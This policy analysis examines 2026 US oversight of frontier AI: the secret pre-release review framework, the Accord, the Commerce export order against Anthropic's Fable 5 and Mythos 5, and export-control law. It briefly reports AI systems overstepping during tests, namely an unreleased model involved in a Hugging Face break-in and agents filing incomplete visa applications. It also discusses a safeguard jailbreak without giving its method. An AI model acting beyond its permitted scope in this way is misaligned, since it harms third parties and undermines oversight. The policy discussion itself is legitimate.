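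"Licensing" therefore describes the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly accurately. It is less clear whether the word fits the system in place since August, because too little about that system is public. The present arrangement may be worse for developers than a licence in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the conditions and appeal against a refusal.

Conner also worries about favouritism. He argues that without public rules, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back a company's model while a rival model backed by the president's own family went on sale. He gives no evidence that anything like this has happened. He proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

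### Five questions and a public threshold

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What outsiders know | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold | Publish the types of capability that count and the standard of evidence |
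| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to partners; nothing on extensions | A fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model |
| Who decides who gets access, and how? | Developer and government choose together, by unpublished criteria | Clear criteria that smaller firms and researchers can also use |
| What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? | No known appeal | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
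| What will the public learn, and when? | No commitment to publish results | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

If her rules had applied to GPT-5.6, the government could still have limited the first launch. But it would have had to record "limited deployment" as the outcome, give its reasons in writing, and name a legal authority if it wanted to keep the restriction past the time limit.

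Her last question became more pressing in June when, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the directive came amid growing concern about the misuse of models such as Mythos. The NSA-led group has not promised to replace those reports.

De Mooy uses the example of encryption to answer the usual objection to publishing a threshold, which is that it would reveal how the agencies test. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. For decades American export rules have openly stated the relevant key lengths, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. If a rule drew the line at 56 bits, a company selling a product with 64-bit keys would know immediately that the rule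 applied, but would not learn how quickly the NSA could break either kind.

The comparison is weaker for AI because a designer chooses the length of an encryption key, whereas a developer can only find out how well a model hacks by testing it, and the score depends on the test conditions. The closest public equivalent to key length is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the US threshold and far above the EU one, although its hacking ability would be the same in both places.

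De Mooy knows that compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers can keep a training run just under the limit, better methods get more from the same compute, and a little further training can change what a model does. She would use a public compute limit only to tell developers to expect a review, and would rely on classified tests to assess capability. A written description of worrying skills, such as taking over a simulated company network unaided, could also help developers judge whether to expect a review without revealing the test itself.

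Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified and have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess how the government evaluates models. These centres have secure premises and qualified staff, and they take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

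This plan would probably catch technical errors. But the independence it offers is mainly from the AI companies, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu also concedes that adding another assessor takes time, and a 30-day review has little to spare. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be simpler and would let a rural water company find out whether it was worth applying.

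### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong, because publishing them would help attackers and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

Semafor defends the White House on more unusual grounds, arguing that it has little to hide yet because nobody fully understands how large language models work and no laboratory or agency can certify one as safe. It compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, when decades of regulation and engineering still lay ahead. On this view, the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

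If that is right, a completed review means much less than the public might assume, and companies should not advertise it as a safety certificate. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems and gains from seeing strong models early, so its director has a reason to set the threshold for review low.

Neither argument explains why the White House has withheld the unclassified framework. Attackers would gain little from knowing when the 30 days start or how a developer can appeal, and even less if the rules are still rudimentary. Semafor itself accepts that people would not trust secret methods of approving medicines. Another Just Security article notes that the comparison with drug approval is imperfect, because a drug has a fixed formula while a model's behaviour depends on how people adapt and use it. This difference makes models harder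 to test but does not justify keeping the procedure secret.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the secrecy "baffling". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, since they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, so size alone does not determine who has seen the rules. It is also unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

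Campaigners on the left and right had jointly asked for the framework to be published by early September. In mid-October, Conner wrote that the administration had still not released it. By early December, neither the framework's text nor the result of any review under it was public.

### The Accord, the task force and Congress

Since September the White House has put more of its public effort into promises by the companies. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an arrangement he called "self-policing". Trump has told officials to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight.

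The Accord covers harm that a model does before its release, which a pre-release review can miss. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The signatories promised to monitor models during training as well as after launch, and to stop them from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company hires its own auditor under the Accord, whereas the June order lets government staff use the model.

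On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The public will be able to see whether a company has appointed an auditor, but the agreed dates include none for publishing the auditor's findings.

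On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. The force has 120 days to report, or until 1 February if the count began with the announcement. RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that at its first meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to study cyber security, biosecurity and control over models.

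The task force may recommend that AI laboratories be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to reports about its charter relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton argued for better incident reporting after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He insists in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that a developer is responsible for what its product does. Under a reporting duty, officials would learn about harm after it happened, but the duty would not settle who may release a model.

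Congress could settle that question, and several bills take different approaches to it. De Mooy says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of serious incidents. Conner sees the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the kind of law he wants.

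*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Trahan has also criticised the task force for lacking authority from Congress.

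Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and they take control of both chambers in January. They can then hold the hearings that Conner wants and demand to see the framework. Changing the law will be harder if Trump objects, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

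## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to force a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export rules to do so, in a letter sent only to Anthropic.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

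On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

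Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that his definition of a foreign national covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It also covers organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a French engineer visiting an office in Ohio use Fable, but not to let an American in the same office use it.

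Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. This is plausible, since it put more pressure on the government than a partial shutdown would have. But the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, which is reason enough to be cautious. Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for some American partners, since it knew who they were, but each partner would first have had to separate its foreign staff from the rest.

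### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's explanation a day later in a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic gave its fullest reply at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Albergotti (2026) reported another motive in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

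| Account | Who gives it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted partner found a jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw Fable | Sacks; unnamed officials give a similar account | Anthropic confirms that Amazon's report exists. The refusal rests on the administration's word. |
| The finding was narrow, and models already on sale could do the same | Anthropic | The company's own tests, on models it names |
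| The researchers did ordinary defensive work | Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security | Her reading of Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed her |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One unnamed person, cited by Albergotti | No public document. Anthropic says officials did not raise it. |

Both sides agree that Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, but they disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to respond. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic said that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence. If the 1 p.m. call was as vague as the company's source claims, Anthropic could not have fixed the problem before the deadline. But by the time its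 leaders argued against the order, they knew enough about the finding to dispute its importance.

Their technical argument depends on the margin of safety that Fable's strict filters leave around dangerous requests. Similarly, a shop might ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. If a 22-year-old slips past, they have evaded the check, but the shop has not sold alcohol to a child. Anthropic thinks Amazon's researchers got into this margin but no further.

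The company supports this by reporting that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not mention in its first statement that in one case Fable had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited. The company says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

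These tests show that the output in Amazon's report was not especially dangerous, but not how far a more determined person could have gone with the same method. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. That argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to the exceptional hacking skill that Fable shares with Mythos. Anthropic says it did not, and Moussouris thought the response "way out of line" with the research. The government has published nothing to contradict them, so the public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon found.

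A jailbreak of Fable does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Mythos users already had the cyber functions that Fable's filters block. Concern about who had access to Mythos would explain it better. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. On 26 June, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described American concern that one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. But giving a model to a partner with Chinese ties is different from a China-linked group gaining access to it. Officials may also have included Mythos simply because both products use the same model.

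Sacks denied that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had influenced the decision.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order also affected the NSA, which the president had just put in charge of judging such models. Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, although one of them thought it might still be able to use earlier versions (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

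Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the company's newest models. This was a practical problem because the people who repair a model's safeguards need to use the model. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much the ban slowed the repair.

More than 100 security executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, led the group, which addressed its letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media. They also wanted an "open, scientific and transparent" way of assessing AI risks in future, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports. They argued that taking strong tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous because Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

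They also wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models. This weakens both the case for the order and the claim that it did great harm. A defender who could switch to Opus 4.8 for the same task lost some time and perhaps some quality. Partners in the middle of work that only Mythos did well lost the most, but nobody has published a count of them. The government's position has the opposite problem, because if Mythos was far ahead of every other model, defenders lost a great deal when it disappeared.

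On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick, calling the order a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

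### The terms for bringing the models back

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, Annex A, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick kept the right to alter the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

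The list had more than 100 names, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a Reuters source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Semafor says it also included government agencies. These were American institutions, so a European utility that had joined Glasswing in early June still had to wait. Foreign engineers at an American partner could use Mythos, while engineers at a foreign partner could not, even if they had the same nationalities. By then the government was in effect treating a place on the list as a better guide to risk than a user's nationality.

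Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter seen by Reuters. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as extending the last commitment to "future models". In a public post quoted by CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick described the process as work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

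Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them.
- The company will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
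- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The early access resembles the voluntary review in the June executive order, except that Anthropic promised it while one of its main products was under a government ban.

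Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it interrupts programmers' harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted.

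Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

### Was the order justified?

Speed is the best argument for the order. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and the models were off by Friday night. The new review framework was voluntary and would not be ready until August. An export letter required no public consultation or new law, and Just Security notes that Commerce had fairly regularly used such private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

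If a bypass had given the public access to Mythos's abilities, even a few days might have mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. He contrasts this reasoning with an "incremental-risk" approach, which restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something they could not get elsewhere.

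Anthropic used the incremental-risk approach when it compared Amazon's results with those of other models. An administration official used a version of it when telling Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. The official was judging the underlying model, while Anthropic was judging what one bypass had extracted from it. Both comparisons are useful, but Anthropic's is much quicker to make, and the company had already made a first version when it published its statement on 12 June.

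The need to act quickly therefore justifies the first few days of the order better than the remaining two weeks. CAISI had the expertise to check whether other models could reproduce Amazon's results. If they could, the government would have had good reason to restore access to Fable while Anthropic improved the filter.

The order's breadth is harder to defend. Lutnick relied partly on a rule aimed at military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using it against every foreign person. The secrecy also did more damage than it would have in a dispute over one shipment of chips, because customers and allied governments had to plan without knowing what the problem was or how long it would last. The government could have explained its concern to Anthropic in confidence and described it to the public in general terms without helping anyone repeat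 the bypass.

Several narrower orders were at least conceivable in practice, whatever their legal merits:

| Narrower order | What it would have preserved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 only | Mythos 5 for vetted defenders, including the NSA | No help if the real concern was a Mythos partner |
| Exempt vetted organisations and Anthropic's staff from the start | Most defensive use of Mythos 5, and the staff's repair work | Officials would have needed to check the list quickly |
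| Restrict access only in named countries | Both models for Americans and most allies | An attacker could disguise their location |
| Suspend both models for a week, renewable only with written reasons | The government's ability to act within a day | Some dangers take longer than a week to assess |

The first option fits the documented concern best. If Amazon's finding was the only reason for the order, suspending Fable alone would have dealt with it, and the organisations on Annex A would not have lost Mythos for two weeks. If officials were also worried about one Mythos partner, they could have ordered Anthropic to end that partner's access.

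The second option is close to what Lutnick granted on 26 June. The third is less proportionate than it looks, because Anthropic already barred access from China, and people can use a jailbreak of a public product from an account in any country. To stop that, the government had to get Fable either fixed or withdrawn for everyone, including Americans. It was withdrawn for everyone, even though the order mentioned only foreigners.

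Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could in future publish technical criteria for worrying models in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know when to expect restrictions. This would have been too slow for the night of 12 June, but it would make the next emergency order less surprising.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A government could use such a scale to decide whether to request a fix, suspend one product or order a full shutdown. The government should do its own scoring, because the companies writing the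 scale also sell the models.

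## What counts as an export when the model is an online service

The June order required Anthropic to get an export licence before it gave any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export law mostly concerns things that leave the country, but a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. Reddie notes that the weights typically stay on American servers while access to the model's abilities crosses borders. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, running the model, or the capability. The legal definitions are fairly clear about the weights but much less clear about the other two.

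### The legal definitions

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The Commerce Department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In these rules, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, make or use a product, such as a blueprint or a repair manual. Four kinds of transaction can require a licence:

- An export sends an item out of the United States by any means, including email.
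- A re-export sends it on from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.
- A deemed export releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's own country. Permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign.

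People write and read a program as source code, and a machine runs it as object code. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

Most exports need no licence. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a classification number, which the exporter checks against the destination to see whether a licence is required. An item not on the list usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is meant for a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. Software that anyone may freely download is mostly outside the regulations, so a developer can publish open weights without a licence.

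The Act also directs agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that older controls miss. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would slow its spread or affect American research, and they must let the public comment. Commerce can then impose controls, including interim ones that it applies by telling a single company it needs a licence.

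Several parts of the EAR let BIS do something similar through an "is informed" letter, which warns a company that a particular export might be put to a forbidden use. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June letter cited the emerging-technologies section and the rule on foreign military intelligence. The emerging-technologies basis looks weak. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on artificial intelligence as a broad category, which is very different from identifying two models that appeared eight years later.

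A company has few ways to contest such a letter. The Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Act. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But even a valid letter can only require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer, so the definitions of those terms still matter.

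### Five cases

| Case | Is there an export? | Is a licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends the weights abroad | Yes | Usually not, unless the destination, recipient or use is restricted |
| A foreign engineer in California reads the weights | Yes, if weights count as technology | Usually not; it depends partly on the engineer's nationality |
| A user abroad receives an ordinary answer | Not of the model, on BIS's past reading | No |
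| The answer contains working exploit code | Yes, of the code | Sometimes |
| A US bank's staff in London use the model | Not of the model, on BIS's past reading | No |

The law is clearest about sending weights abroad. A developer exports the weights if it emails them to Paris or copies them to its own data centre in Frankfurt to give German customers faster answers. The EAR make an exception for files that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, subject to conditions on where they are stored. This exception can cover backup copies, but not copies used to run the model, because the data centre has to decrypt those.

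Whether giving a foreign engineer in California access to model weights counts as an export depends partly on whether the weights are technology or object code. In 2025 BIS put them in a technology category, which would make showing them to the engineer a deemed export. But BIS has since deleted that category, and a file of numbers that only a machine can use resembles object code. The engineer must also actually see the weights, because BIS has said, as the Harvard Law Review points out, that potential access is not a release.

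A user abroad who asks an online model to summarise a contract receives the summary but not the model. BIS (2014) considered a similar case, in which an online shop's customers used all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises BIS's historical position that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, provided they cannot download the software and receive no other code, licence key or controlled technology.

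A cyber-capable model can fail that last condition, because it may write code and send it to the user. A cloud provider becomes subject to the EAR once it transmits software or technology to a customer, according to National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014). The developer's system writes and sends the code even when the user asks for it, so the developer may not be able to rely on DeButts's (2014) advice that a provider is not the exporter of transfers that its users initiate. That advice concerned customers moving their own files.

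The exploit code may need a licence if it falls under the control list, which covers tools specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing such software. Intrusion software roughly means software that defeats a computer's protections to take data, change it or run someone else's instructions. A finished exploit may be intrusion software, which the list does not control on its own, but a detailed explanation of how to build one may be controlled technology. Exceptions cover much defensive work.

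This gives the June order little support. The order applied to the models themselves and, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not refer to individual answers. Commerce could not treat Anthropic as having already exported exploit code that no one had yet requested.

Like other users abroad, the bank's London staff export nothing by asking the model questions. If the bank sent its own copy of the weights to a London server, that would be an export to Britain, even though the bank is American. Showing that copy to a French analyst in the London office could then be a deemed re-export to France. The June order applied mostly regardless of location. It covered the bank's British staff, but covered their American colleagues only if the office was a subsidiary incorporated in Britain.

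Commerce's letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations "including deemed exports and reexports". The department evidently thought that using the model could count as a release of technology. That is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because reading a model's answers does not reveal its weights or source code. For ordinary use, the order seems to have gone beyond the rules as BIS had explained them.

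### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried to control widely used software before. Until 1996 it classed most commercial encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, so Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a weaker version abroad.

From the start of 1997, Commerce let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. That January, a Berkeley graduate student broke a 40-bit test key in about three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but the following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that broke one in 56 hours. Foreign companies were selling stronger products by then, and in 2000 the government dropped the key-length limits for most commercial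 exports, subject to a technical review.

The numerical limit was clear, but faster computers made it obsolete within a few years. It also weakened the security of foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. Commerce made an early exception for banks in 1998, when it allowed exports of strong encryption to financial institutions in 45 countries. This suggests that a rule for AI models could also treat the bank in London differently from an anonymous user.

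Commerce also wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption. Posting the software online where foreigners could download it counted as an export unless the site took precautions, such as checking the internet address of each computer that requested a copy. The department could try a special definition for hosted models too, but that would be a bigger step because people who use a hosted model don't receive a copy of it, as people who downloaded encryption software did.

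Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. The full court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The 1999 decision is therefore influential but not binding.

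Bernstein's victory would be of limited help to an AI developer, because people can read source code but can't follow an argument in a list of billions of weights. The panel's concern about official discretion applies more directly to the events of June, when one official could demand a licence by private letter and choose who was exempt. A developer would have a better free-speech argument against a government attempt to stop it publishing research code than against restrictions on a commercial service.

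### Intrusion software and the researchers' objections

The control list's entries on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on military and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its 41 members agreed to restrict tools for making and running intrusion software because they were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

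BIS published a draft American version of the controls in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to the company. A multinational might have needed one to discuss a flaw with foreign engineers on its own security team. Google predicted that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences. Researchers also feared that the rule would hinder bug bounties, because people in many countries report flaws to companies elsewhere.

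The draft was flawed because it described tools and information by what they could do, and attackers and defenders need much the same things. BIS withdrew it, and American negotiators went back to the other members. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the June order, advised the negotiators. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, with a further exception for much legitimate security work.

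The United States took more than eight years to turn the agreement into a workable rule, which is far too slow for a model that may have competitors within weeks. But public consultation exposed mistakes that officials repeated in June with Anthropic's foreign employees, and an emergency order could copy the exemption that came out of that consultation.

### The weight control that never took effect

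In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of some models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), another Wiley summary, the rule created an export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending those weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 allies and trading partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refused the rest.

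The rule could also cover weights made abroad if the developer had trained the model on certain advanced chips covered by American export rules. Without that provision, a company could have avoided the control by training the model abroad. But the entry concerned possession of the weights, so an engineer in Brazil could have used an American chatbot without receiving anything on the list.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*). BIS formally removed the weight control, the only list entry written for the weights of frontier models, in November 2026. By then the government was showing more interest in restricting frontier models, and the department had used export powers against two models five months earlier.

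A developer that sold the weights of a dangerous closed model to a company in a country with no special restrictions might not need a licence unless BIS sent it a letter first. This gap is strange because an emergency order has already covered a hosted service, which the developer can monitor and switch off. A control on weights would at least cover the transaction that the definitions most clearly treat as an export, although it would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

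### The November rule on renting chips

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent time on them. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but they could apparently still use those chips lawfully in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS's advice had encouraged this view. BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out their computers for customers to store data or run programs. It concluded that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A 2011 opinion applied the same reasoning to deemed exports, and BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014.

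On 15 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule that narrows this advice. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The rule took effect on 19 November. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain customers more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Splitting the work between linked data centres does not avoid the limit.

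A chip seller also has to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not tell the seller, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt if the exporter reports them.

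### What 12 million means in chips

The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. For one chip, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula starts with a 2 because it counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a customer would need 758 chips to pass it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

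| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These figures come from National Law Review, which notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

The new limit is low compared with what it takes to train a frontier model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train such a model from scratch in any useful time but could adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

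### Computing power is not the same as a model

The November rule governs chips and the computing power they provide. It does not require a licence when someone in Shanghai or London sends a question to a model hosted in Virginia. Its text does not even cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States.

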